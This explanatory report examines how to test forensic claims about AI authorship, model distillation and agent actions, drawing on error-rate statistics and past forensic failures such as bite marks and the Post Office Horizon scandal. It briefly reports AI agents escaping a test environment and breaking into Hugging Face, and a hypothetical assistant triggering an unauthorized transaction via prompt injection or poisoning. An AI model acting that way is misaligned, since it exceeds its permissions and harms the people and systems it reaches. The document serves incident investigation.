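# Evidence Standards for Forensic Claims About What AI Systems Wrote and Did

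## The three kinds of claim and the ideas needed to test them

A forensic claim is a technical statement about a past event, made to people who must decide a dispute, a disciplinary case or the cause of an incident. Fingerprint matches and ballistics reports are familiar examples. People now also make three kinds of forensic claim about artificial intelligence (AI). The first, an authorship claim, is that a machine wrote a text that a person presented as their own. The second, a model attribution, is that an output or a whole AI model comes from a particular AI system. The third, a claim about an agent, is that the agent did a particular thing for a particular reason. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands or sending messages.

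*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a typical authorship case. A biology student submits a fluent, orderly essay, and the instructor pastes it into a detector, which is software that scores a text, image or recording for signs that AI produced it. The score comes back as "98% AI-generated". If the course forbade AI, that score nearly amounts to an accusation. A similar case arose at Adelphi University in New York in November 2024, when a history professor reported a first-year student, Orion Newby, after the detection service Turnitin gave an essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%. Adelphi upheld the finding, but a state judge annulled it in January 2026 (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

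The best-known model attribution of 2026 concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16. Six days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Distilling a model means training another, usually weaker, model on its outputs. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence. China's government also rejected the charge, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

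The agent case comes from the same month. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's finding that models the company was testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The people who make these claims usually have something at stake, and the people who judge them usually cannot check the technical part themselves. Teachers accuse students. Editors screen submissions with detectors, and writers contest the flags, as Johnston (2026) reported in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* AI companies accuse competitors. OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on September 30, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Governments make such claims too. The NSA and two other US agencies issued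 an advisory naming six Chinese companies on September 8, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The claims are judged by faculty committees, publishers, courts, regulators and officials weighing sanctions. Sometimes one party fills both roles. At Adelphi the officer who issued the finding also ruled on the appeal, and OpenAI wrote the report on its own models' break-in, though with help from the security firm CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. None of this makes a claim false, but it is a reason to insist on claims in a form that an outsider could test.

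### Error rates, base rates and standards of proof

Every method for checking such claims makes mistakes, and nobody can count them without items whose correct answer, called the ground truth, is already known. For example, if students wrote two hundred essays by hand in a supervised exam hall, we know that people wrote all of them. We don't have that knowledge about an essay that a student emailed in from home, which is why its authorship can be disputed.

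Suppose a detector flags 10 of the 200 human-written exam essays and misses 40 of 200 essays that a researcher generated with a language model. Its false-positive rate, the share of items without the property that the method wrongly marks as having it, is 5%. Its false-negative rate, the share of items with the property that the method misses, is 20%. A single accuracy figure of 87.5% (350 right out of 400) would hide the difference between these rates. That difference matters because the two errors affect different people, and a false positive affects someone who did nothing wrong.

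The base rate is how common a property is among the cases being examined, before testing. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. In a pile of 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-generated, it produces about 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so a flagged essay has only about a 16% chance of being AI-generated. If half the pile is AI-generated, the same detector's flags are right 95% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule for combining error rates with the base rate. A teacher cannot work out from an error rate alone how likely it is that a flagged student cheated.

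Validation means measuring a method's errors on material like that in the case, with ground truth known. A developer who tests a detector on admission-test essays has validated it only for such essays. Its error rate on a history assignment by a first-year student who had a tutor's help is still unknown, and could be much higher or lower. Schnell points to studies of different detectors on different groups of writers, one with near-perfect results and the other with very bad ones. Error rates also affect whether American federal courts admit expert evidence. Judges there apply the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, as Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, and the factors they consider include a technique's known or potential error rate, whether the technique can be tested, and whether specialists accept it.

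The standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before finding against someone. The balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence, requires the fact to be more likely than not. Most civil suits use this standard, and so does the Adelphi conduct code that Marber applied. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter American standard that requires the fact to be highly probable, and many states apply it to plaintiffs who allege fraud. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves no room for a sensible innocent explanation. Suppose a decision-maker who has heard all the evidence thinks it 70% likely that a consultant passed off machine-written reports as personal work. The client should win an ordinary contract suit that depends on that fact, but would probably lose if the law required clear and convincing evidence. A 70%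 likelihood would not be enough to convict the consultant of a crime.

A detector's 98% cannot be compared directly with any of these standards, because it may not be the probability that a machine wrote the essay. According to Schnell, it might instead be a raw model score rescaled to look like a percentage, a rank within some reference collection, or the share of sentences that the software classed as AI-like. Even a true probability would depend on an assumed base rate. The standard of proof also applies to the whole accusation, and the origin of the words is only one part of that.

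### How to state a claim that someone can test

So "this essay is 98% AI-generated" is not yet a testable claim, because both the number and the term "AI-generated" need definitions. "AI-generated" could mean that some machine-produced words survive in the final text, that a model wrote most of the words, that a model wrote the first draft, that the main argument came from a model, or that the writer could not have produced the work without one. These are different facts about how someone wrote the essay, and one can be true when another is false. Whoever assembled the detector's training and test data also had to decide which texts counted as "AI", and a detector can score very well against those labels without measuring what the teacher wants to know.

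A testable version of a claim specifies the item, the act, the actor, the rough time and the rival account that the evidence is supposed to rule out. For the biology essay, the claim might be that after the instructor set the assignment, the student had a language model compose most of the sentences in the submitted file, rather than composing them personally and then using software to correct the grammar. A series of saved drafts in which the sentences take shape would count heavily against this claim. For Kimi K3, the claim might be that Moonshot collected text that Fable generated and included it in K3's training data. One rival account is that K3's abilities come from Moonshot's own research. Another is that Moonshot gathered web pages on which other people had already posted Fable's answers, in which case K3 might really resemble Fable even though Moonshot never extracted anything from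 Anthropic's service.

People skip the rival account more than any other part, and it does the most work. Forensic scientists call each of the competing accounts a proposition. Evidence supports a proposition only in comparison with another one, so "written by a model" means one thing against "written unaided" and something else against "drafted by a person and polished by a model". Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Say that validation shows a detector flagging 95% of essays that a model wrote outright and 2% of essays that students wrote unaided. A flag is then about 48 times as common under the first account as under the second, and that is strong evidence. Say also that the detector flags 80% of essays that students drafted and a model then polished. Against that alternative a flag is only about 1.2 times as common, which is nearly worthless. Nothing about the essay or the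 software has changed between the two comparisons. (The ratio is what statisticians call a likelihood ratio.)

The accuser should also choose an alternative that is a real possibility in the case, not just the one that makes the evidence look best. At Adelphi there were several. A tutor from a university support program for students with autism and similar conditions had helped Newby with the essay. The professor's report also recorded Newby as saying that AI had not fabricated the essay but that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant; Newby's court petition says that he denied using it to write the essay. The alternatives to "a model wrote this" therefore included "Newby wrote it alone", "Newby wrote it with a tutor" and "Newby wrote it and Grammarly altered the wording". A Turnitin score of 100% could be strong evidence against one of these and weak evidence against another. Marber's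 account of the proceedings gives no sign that anyone at Adelphi compared them.

### From resemblance to a broken rule

Forensic scientists sort propositions into levels, a scheme that Britain's Forensic Science Service developed in the 1990s. In the textbook example, a suspect has glass fragments on their sweater after a shop window is broken. The claim that the fragments came from the window is a source-level proposition. The claim that the suspect smashed the window is an activity-level proposition, and it needs more than matching glass, because the suspect might have walked past while someone else was smashing it. The claim that the suspect committed burglary is an offence-level proposition, which involves questions of intent and law that belong to the court. The levels fit AI authorship well and closely match a chain that Schnell draws from statistical resemblance to a finding of noncompliance.

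| Step | Example | Evidence the step needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resemblance (a finding, below the levels) | This text resembles AI output | A detector score or an expert's list of features |
| Source | A model produced this text | Error rates on comparable texts, including edited and tutored ones; reasons to set aside other explanations of the style |
| Activity | This student had a model write it | Draft history, chat or account records, the student's own account, a check on whether someone else used the tool |
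| Offence | This student broke the course rule | The wording of the rule, what it permits, whether the student had notice of it |

No step follows from the one before it. Human prose can resemble a model's, and a model's prose can be revised until it no longer looks like a model's. A student can write every sentence and still have used forbidden help, or can use a permitted grammar tool and do nothing wrong. Schnell thinks a detector may contribute at the first step or the first two, depending on what its makers validated it to distinguish. That seems right, and it means that a score a university cites as evidence of cheating is at least two steps short of establishing it.

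Better evidence for the activity step usually comes from outside the finished text. Drafts and notes made during the writing are the most direct. Schnell also suggests asking the student to defend the argument or extend it to a new example, which produces new observations under controlled conditions. However, this tests whether the student understands the essay, and a student can understand an essay that a model wrote or answer questions poorly about one they wrote without help.

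According to Newsday, the Adelphi professor did not treat the score as "conclusive proof" on its own. He also thought the essay too advanced for a first-year student, found that it strayed from the course's focus and lacked required details, and noticed references to works he had not assigned. These are sensible grounds for suspicion. But one might expect advanced prose and unassigned references if a tutor had helped heavily with the essay, as well as if a model had written it. They are some evidence that Newby did not write it alone, but much weaker evidence that a model rather than a tutor was involved.

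Whether a student misused AI depends as much on the rule as on the text. The syllabus barred AI tools from the class entirely, even for brainstorming. A student could break that rule by asking a chatbot for a topic and then writing every word unaided, and analysis of the essay's style would probably not reveal it. Marber did not decide whether Newby used AI or how accurate detectors are. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline asks whether the university acted arbitrarily or departed from its own rules, and she based her decision on the university's weak reasons and faulty procedure.

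Distillation charges move through the same levels, but the accuser may have good evidence about conduct and little about the finished product. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accounts belonged to those companies, this is activity-level evidence that they collected outputs. It does not establish that any given model learned from them, and Anthropic published it five months before Kimi K3 came out. Kratsios's statement was about K3 itself. To support it, an investigator would want Moonshot's training records, or a test of K3 that gives different results depending on whether Fable's outputs were in its training data. The offence step depends on contracts and access rules. Anthropic describes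 distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, and objects that the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

### What an agent did, why, and who is responsible

For agents, the order of questions is slightly different. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the investigator's job as reconstructing what the system did, why it did it, and who or what is responsible. The first question combines source and activity. Investigators must establish that certain commands ran or certain messages went out, and that this agent issued them rather than a person at the keyboard, an intruder with the same password or a different program. The main evidence is the transcript, the stored record of an agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results, which investigators can check against the logs of whatever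 system the agent touched. Even an agent's owner does not always know that the agent was responsible for an event. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI learned only afterwards that its own models were the intruders.

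Why an agent acted is a separate question with its own alternatives, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun have a good example. A financial advice firm deploys an assistant that it builds on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and in the end it triggers an unauthorized transaction. The transaction record may settle what happened, and still leave five plausible causes:

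- someone poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model
- someone corrupted an entry in the store of documents that the assistant consults
- an outsider planted instructions in text that the assistant read (a prompt injection)
- an update changed the model's behavior
- the checks on the transaction tool were too weak

How an investigator can use this list depends on access level, meaning how much of the system they can reach. The firm holds the prompts, the document store and the logs, so it can look for a corrupted entry or a planted instruction, but it cannot inspect the model's internals. The model's provider can examine the weights and the training data. An outside regulator that sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from behavior, so it should report a weaker conclusion. Because their access differs, the three could disagree even if all are competent and honest.

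Responsibility depends on the cause, but the cause alone does not settle it. "The AI did it" may correctly answer the first question without establishing who is responsible. If an outsider planted instructions, the outsider is to blame, and perhaps so is the firm that let the assistant move money without a human's approval. If an update changed the model's behavior, responsibility depends on the contract between firm and provider and on whether anybody gave warning or ran tests. These are questions about duties and what people could have foreseen. A technical examiner who answers them has moved from the source and activity levels to the offence level without the evidence to do so.

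Claims about agents need a stated alternative as much as claims about essays do. Suppose an agent running a hacking exercise breaks into a live company's servers. It may have mistaken the servers for part of the exercise, or its record may contain clear signs that they were real. The commands could be identical in both cases, so even a log that proves the break-in would not help an investigator choose between the two accounts. The investigator has to find evidence that would differ between them, such as what the agent had read about the target before it started.

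## Lessons from hair comparison, bite marks, bullet lead and the Post Office computer system

For decades, American prosecutors used microscopic hair comparison, bite marks and bullet-lead analysis before anyone measured how often the experts were wrong. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches using records from a faulty accounting system. Fingerprint and firearms examiners also went untested for a long time, but researchers eventually found error rates low enough for the methods to be useful but high enough that juries need to know about them. These histories are a good guide to what can go wrong with forensic claims about AI, although the comparison doesn't hold in every respect.

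### Microscopic hair comparison

A hair examiner compares a hair from the crime scene with one from the suspect under a microscope, looking at features such as color and pigment. A clear difference can rule the suspect out, but a resemblance is much harder to interpret because no national database shows how common each combination of features is. The suspect might be one of a few hundred people whose hair would fit, or one of several million.

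FBI examiners often testified as though they knew whose hair they had examined. According to Wisconsin Watch (2017), some stated or implied that a hair could only have come from one person, and others gave a statistical weight to the resemblance between hairs. The FBI spread these practices through two-week courses that it taught to several hundred state and local examiners over 25 years.

After courts exonerated three men whom juries had convicted partly on the testimony of three different FBI hair examiners, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with two defense groups, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) gives the early results. The government had identified nearly 3,000 cases and had reviewed about 500. In 268 of them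 an examiner had given trial testimony that helped incriminate the defendant, and 257 of those transcripts (96%) contained erroneous statements. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the 35 had been executed.

The 96% refers to testimony that went beyond the science. The reviewers did not recheck whether the hairs came from the defendants, so an examiner could have overstated a comparison that happened to be right. A 2002 study by two FBI scientists, Max Houck and Bruce Budowle, gives a better indication of how often the comparisons were wrong. They ran DNA tests on hairs that examiners had already compared. In 9 of the 80 cases in which the examiner had associated a hair with a particular person, the DNA showed that it came from someone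 else. That is 11% of the positive findings, but it is not a false-positive rate, because it would change with the mix of guilty and innocent suspects.

### Bite marks

The courtroom history of bite marks starts in earnest with *People v. Marx*. A California judge tried Walter Marx for murder and found him guilty of voluntary manslaughter (California Court of Appeal, 1975). Three dentists had testified about a wound on the victim's face, and according to the Death Penalty Information Center they called the teeth that made it "indistinguishably similar" to the defendant's. The court did not regard their method as novel because it consisted of dental X-rays, models and photographs (Miller, Sheets and Bush, 2013). The familiarity of those tools did not show that skin records teeth well enough to identify anybody.

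In 1960 a British anatomist, Ron Fearnhead, had people bite cheese, apples and chocolate and then tried to match the marks to models of their teeth. He succeeded, but a model from someone outside the experiment fitted the marks equally well. He concluded that courts should never admit identifications from bruises in flesh.

In *Bitemark Analysis*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022) searched more than 400 sources for evidence that people's front teeth are distinctive, that skin records them accurately, and that examiners can interpret the marks. They found that the data supported none of these premises.

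The evidence for distinctive teeth relied on a 1984 study of 397 bites in wax, which put the number of possible tooth arrangements in the lower jaw at about 6 trillion. Such figures come from multiplying the number of possible positions for each tooth. For example, six teeth with about 135 positions each would give 135 to the sixth power, or roughly 6 trillion. The multiplication is valid only if each tooth's position is independent of the others, and the 1984 study did not test for correlations. A 2011 study repeated the analysis, compared 3D scans of 344 sets of teeth, and found similar sets more often than the original figure would allow.

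The bigger problem is that skin distorts bite marks. In one experiment, researchers pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers who held their arms in different positions, and the apparent width of individual teeth changed by as much as 54%. Examiners also disagree about what they see. In a 2015 study, Freeman and Pretty showed 39 analysts photographs of 100 injuries and asked whether there was enough information to judge, whether the injury was a human bite mark, and whether it had distinct arches and tooth marks. At least 90% of the analysts agreed on all three answers in only 8 of the 100 cases. Analysts who agree could all be wrong, but when they disagree about whether an injury is a bite at all, some of them must be wrong.

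In *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, forensic dentists objected that the NIST review made broad generalizations and misused terms. They also argued that NIST should have invited forensic dentists with a range of views. This second complaint seems weak, because NIST funded a two-day workshop in 2019 and sought out forensic dentists who disagreed with one another.

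Nearly 50 people attended the workshop, and two forensic dentists sat on the committee that planned it. NIST made only minor updates after public comment and finalized the review in March 2023. By then, the forensic dentists' own professional board had retreated far from *Marx*. Its 2018 guidelines allow an analyst to conclude that a person is excluded, that the person is not excluded, or that the evidence is inconclusive. They do not approve the word "match".

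### Bullet lead

Bullet-lead analysis failed differently, because its measurements were good. When police had no gun, or a bullet was too mangled to show barrel marks, FBI examiners measured seven elements in the lead, including arsenic, antimony and copper, and compared the amounts with those in the suspect's cartridges. If all seven agreed within the measurement error, the examiner called the bullets "analytically indistinguishable" and testified that they probably came from the same source. The FBI (2007) counted about 2,500 cases from the early 1980s to 2004, and the results reached trial in fewer than 20% of them.

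In 2002 the FBI asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US national academies, to assess its method of comparing the composition of bullet lead. The resulting report, *Forensic Analysis* (2004), approved of the instruments and the choice of elements but did not support the inference that a bullet with the same composition as a suspect's ammunition came from that ammunition. One uniform volume of molten lead can yield from 12,000 to 35 million small-caliber bullets, so two matching bullets may come from different boxes. A single box can also contain as many as 14 different compositions, so two bullets from the same box may not match. The council's committee also had no usable data on where manufacturers' bullets ended up, so nobody could say how many matching bullets were for sale in the suspect's town.

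The FBI claimed that its procedure would falsely match two bullets about once in 2,500 comparisons. Americans were buying from an annual production of about 9 billion bullets, so at that rate about 3.6 million bullets from a single year would falsely match any given bullet. This estimate accepts the FBI's figure and treats each bullet as an independent draw, although matching bullets tend to ship together. Even if a false match is unlikely in any one comparison, a very large number of innocent people could own matching bullets.

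The FBI first responded by pointing to about 50 peer-reviewed publications behind the technique. It then suspended the tests and ended them in 2005, mainly because neither scientists nor manufacturers could say definitively what a match signified. *Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies* (LeBeau, 2013) lists slightly different reasons, including the press calling the method "junk science", and maintains that the method's foundation was valid. It also describes a review of testimony, in which reviewers judged 150 of 232 transcripts inappropriate because the examiner had linked a bullet to a single box, had otherwise overstated the match, or had failed to mention that many unrelated bullets would match too. A witness can make that last error without saying anything false.

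### The Post Office's Horizon system

From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in all its branches. Horizon recorded each transaction and used the total to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should hold (2 Hare Court, 2021). When the cash in a branch fell short of that figure, the Post Office held the postmaster liable. In many cases it also prosecuted, arguing that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss.

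Bugs sometimes made Horizon report losses that did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the system went live. It found that a number of Post Office employees also knew or should have known, while the organization "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived.

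An estimated 736 people faced Post Office prosecutions between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024). A group lawsuit by about 555 claimants established in 2019 that Horizon was unreliable. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of 42 convictions, holding that the defendants could not have had a fair trial and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. It upheld the other three because those cases did not depend on Horizon's figures. Williams writes that many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted and many thousands wrongly held responsible for losses, and that about 10,000 are eligible for compensation. The Independent reports that he found a real possibility that 13 suicides were connected to Horizon. As of November 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had not yet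 published the remaining volumes of its report, in which Williams has promised to set out the evidence about who knew what.

Of the four failures, Horizon, the Post Office computer system, most resembles a dispute over an AI agent's logs. The Post Office treated a computer's record of an event as proof that the event had happened, rather than comparing two patterns and declaring a match. A legal presumption that computers work properly supported this.

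### What the scientific reviews asked for

In 2009, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (NAS) published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a broad review commissioned by Congress. The committee concluded that no one had rigorously shown that any forensic method other than nuclear DNA analysis could consistently connect evidence to a specific person or source. It also found weaknesses in validation, training and reporting. Its main recommendation was a new federal agency for forensic science, which Congress never created.

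The problem the committee described was partly cultural. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, write that examiners long treated experience as proof of accuracy. They reproduce a caricature by Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, in which a witness claims an error rate of zero because every defendant he testified against was convicted. The witness's reasoning fails because casework has no ground truth, and a conviction that rests on an examiner's evidence cannot confirm that the evidence was correct.

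In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advised President Obama, turned the NAS committee's concerns into a two-part test. Foundational validity means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner in a given case can apply the method reliably, did so, and described the result without claiming more than the studies support. A method can pass the first part and fail the second, for example if an examiner skips a step in a valid fingerprint method or the print is far more smudged than any in the studies.

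Many of the methods PCAST considered depend on an examiner's judgment, so there was no formula to inspect. PCAST therefore required black-box studies, which score examiners' answers without considering how they reached them. It wanted many examiners, samples that resemble casework, organizers with no stake in the result, and more than one study by independent groups. It also wanted open designs, in which the correct source may be missing from the samples. In a closed design the correct source is always present, so an examiner can solve the hard items by elimination. Closed firearms studies had produced far lower error rates than the one open study. PCAST found bite-mark analysis "far from meeting such standards".

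### Fingerprints and firearms under test

The main fingerprint study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), was by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, with FBI support. It tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. Each pair had a latent print, the kind people leave on objects, and a clean reference print. The false-positive rate was 0.1%, and five examiners made all the false identifications. The false-negative rate was 7.5%, and 85% of examiners missed at least one true match. No two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent second examination would have caught every one.

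A study of Miami-Dade examiners looks much worse, with 42 false identifications among 995 conclusive answers on prints from different people, or 4.2%. If one removes 35 that looked like clerical mistakes, the rate falls to 0.7%. I would hesitate to remove them

 entirely, because an innocent defendant suffers as much from a clerical mistake as from a misread print. PCAST judged fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, but said that juries should hear the error rates. Allowing for the limited size of the studies, it reckoned that the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 on the FBI data and 1 in 18 on the Miami-Dade data.

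For firearms, PCAST found only one suitable study, which David Baldwin and colleagues at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa completed in 2014. They sent each of 218 examiners 15 sets of fired cartridge cases and asked whether the questioned case in each set came from the same gun as three reference cases. It did in five of the sets. PCAST concluded that firearms comparison fell short of foundational validity because one study was not enough. A later study by Keith Monson and colleagues, with 173 examiners, found false-positive rates of 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases.

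### How to count "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners may answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive", and researchers disagree about what to do with the last of these. The Ames results show why it matters:

| Answer | Different guns (2,178 comparisons) | Same gun (1,090 comparisons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | 22 | 1,075 |
| Inconclusive | 735 | 11 |
| Elimination | 1,421 | 4 |

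If inconclusive answers are acceptable, the false-positive rate is 22 out of 2,178, or 1.0%. Excluding them makes it 22 out of 1,443, or 1.5%. PCAST preferred to exclude them because a defendant normally faces an examiner who did reach a conclusion. If every inconclusive answer on a different-gun pair is an error, the rate of wrong answers is 757 out of 2,178, or 35%.

Defenders of the 1.0% figure argue that "inconclusive" is the honest answer when the marks carry too little information, and that nobody goes to prison because of it. Critics such as Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich reply that it can be a wrong answer when the marks carry enough. They also worry that examiners could game the test. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" on 98 of 100 pairs and gets the other two right has a perfect score, but may behave quite differently in real cases.

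The table gives the critics some support. If examiners said "inconclusive" only because of poor marks, the answer should be about equally common in both columns, but they gave it for 34% of different-gun pairs and 1% of same-gun pairs. Some laboratories don't allow examiners to eliminate a gun on the basis of fine marks alone, which explains part of the gap. Whatever the cause, an inconclusive answer in this study was about 33 times as common when the guns differed, so a jury that treated it as neutral would be unfair to the defendant. It is probably best to publish the whole table, so that anyone can calculate the rate or likelihood ratio they need. The same applies to an AI detector that returns "unclear" for a third of human essays.

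### Why the faults lasted

The unmeasured error rates and inflated testimony survived for so long partly because courts follow earlier courts. In 1981 a New York court held that bite-mark evidence was established enough for judges to admit it without new proof of its reliability in each case (ruling on Leagle, a legal database). As of June 2024, 15 years after the NAS report and 8 after PCAST's, no American court had ruled bite marks inadmissible, according to *Once Bitten, Courts Aren’t Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again* (Morgan, 2024).

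Gordon (2026), in *Old habits die hard*, attributes much of this to judges' psychology. In an information cascade, for example, each judge treats the earlier rulings as evidence and adds another for the next judge to rely on, though none of them has examined the science. She also blames a preference for the status quo and a tendency to see harm from inaction as less serious than harm from action. Deferring to precedent is also part of a judge's job, so we can't tell from the rulings alone whether judges were biased or doing their duty. Either way, twenty rulings may contain no more scientific evidence than the first.

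The other reason is that the people best placed to find the faults lacked access to the information they needed. The FBI had not published its bullet-lead protocol, and the National Research Council's committee came to believe that examiners were no longer following the written version. A defense expert who obtained the document would have been criticizing the wrong procedure. The postmasters were worse off, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that could have cleared them. The Court of Appeal called the failures of disclosure and investigation "egregious", according to New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021). Many AI disputes are similar, because the company that makes the detector or runs the agent usually holds the records that would expose a fault.

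### Where AI differs

Software is much cheaper to test than people. Ulery and colleagues needed 169 volunteers to make thousands of comparisons for their fingerprint study, while a researcher can run a detector on 100,000 texts at little cost. This matters because rare errors take large tests to measure. If a method makes no mistakes in n independent trials, one can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of fewer than one false flag in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 human-written texts with no false flags. No fingerprint study comes close to that size. Detector makers have little excuse for not measuring their error rates, though a test on 30,000 professional news articles would still reveal little about the error rate on first-year students' writing.

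A person's fingerprints stay much the same for life, so a study from 2011 is still informative, but AI companies replace their models within months. A detector that caught 95% of last year's machine-written essays may catch far fewer of this year's. Human writing changes more slowly, so a new model is mainly likely to raise the false-negative rate. But when the vendor retrains the detector to keep up, the false-positive rate can change too. Foundational validity therefore applies only to a particular version of the detector, tested on the output of particular models, and lapses when either changes. Horizon also changed, though more slowly. The Post Office replaced it in 2010 and again in 2017, the 2010 version had bugs of its own, and Williams now doubts the assumption that the current one is much more robust.

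Software errors also repeat in a way that human errors don't. A second fingerprint examiner would have caught all the false identifications in the 2011 study, but running the same detector twice on the same essay adds no new evidence. A second detector is also an imperfect check if it was trained on similar data, because both may misjudge the same kind of writer. And one fault can affect every customer at once. Horizon's bugs affected branches across the country, and each postmaster could believe they were the only one with the problem.

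## Measuring how often an AI-text detector is wrong

Anyone with an account can run a detector on texts of known origin and count its mistakes, as several research groups did in 2025 and 2026. The best commercial detectors rarely flagged text that people had written without AI. They flagged much of the text that a model had only reworded, and they sometimes missed most of a new model's output or most of the text that had been through evasion software. Whether any of these results applies to a disputed essay depends on how the researchers chose their texts and what they counted as an error.

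### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity measures how improbable the whole text is according to that model. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly pick probable words. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much predictability varies within a text. The research group Epoch AI lists GPTZero among the detectors that use both.

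The other approach is to train a classifier. A developer labels many human and AI texts and adjusts a neural network until it sorts them correctly. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Both approaches produce a score, and the detector flags a text if its score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

Neither approach shows how the text was written. A plagiarism checker can point to a passage's source, but a detector has no comparable evidence, as the University of Kentucky's teaching center explains in its advice to instructors. Human writing can also have low perplexity. Someone writing in a second language may use a small vocabulary, and someone describing a laboratory method may use the same phrases as everyone else in the field.

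### The limit that overlap sets

If people and machines sometimes write the same things, even an ideal detector will make mistakes. Schnell works out how many with a thought experiment. Imagine two lotteries over all possible essays. The human lottery draws essay x with probability P_H(x), and the AI lottery draws it with probability P_A(x). A coin toss decides which lottery runs, and the detector sees the essay but not the coin. A detector that knew both sets of probabilities would do best by naming whichever lottery was more likely to produce that essay. It would be wrong whenever the less likely lottery was the true source, so its average error is

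½ × the sum, over all essays, of the smaller of P_H(x) and P_A(x).

That sum is the overlap between the lotteries. The total variation distance, TV, is 1 minus the overlap. It is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no essay can come from both. So

best average error = ½ × (1 − TV).

Suppose that only three essays are possible. People write them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the machine writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The smaller of the two probabilities for each essay is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to an overlap of 0.5. TV is therefore also 0.5, and the best possible detector's false-positive and false-negative rates average 25%. A more cautious detector could lower the false-positive rate, but its false-negative rate would rise by at least as much.

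The formula does not give the size of the overlap, so it does not prove that detection can't work, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Test results can put a ceiling on the overlap because no detector can beat the limit, so TV must be at least 1 minus the sum of any tested detector's two error rates. Epoch AI ran Pangram on 495 passages by professional writers and scientists and 297 that AI models wrote from a short prompt, and Pangram classified all of them correctly. Even allowing for sample size, TV between those two kinds of text is probably above 0.98.

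There is no single distribution of human writing or of AI writing. A schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently, and a model's output changes with its version, its prompt and any later editing. A detector for general use has to work for every pairing of human and AI writing, and some pairs are much more alike than the one Epoch AI tested. Schnell cites experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues in which paraphrasing made AI text substantially harder to detect. More text can help, since a longer essay never contains less evidence than its opening paragraph. A watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds to its output) would also help by making AI text differ more from human text.

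### How to run a validation study

The study needs texts that people certainly wrote, so researchers usually choose ones from before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint points out that if these texts are public, the detector's training data may include them, and the detector could be recognizing a text instead of classifying it. To avoid this, the blogger looked for old books with no digital copy. A university could use coursework from its own archive, or essays that students wrote under supervision.

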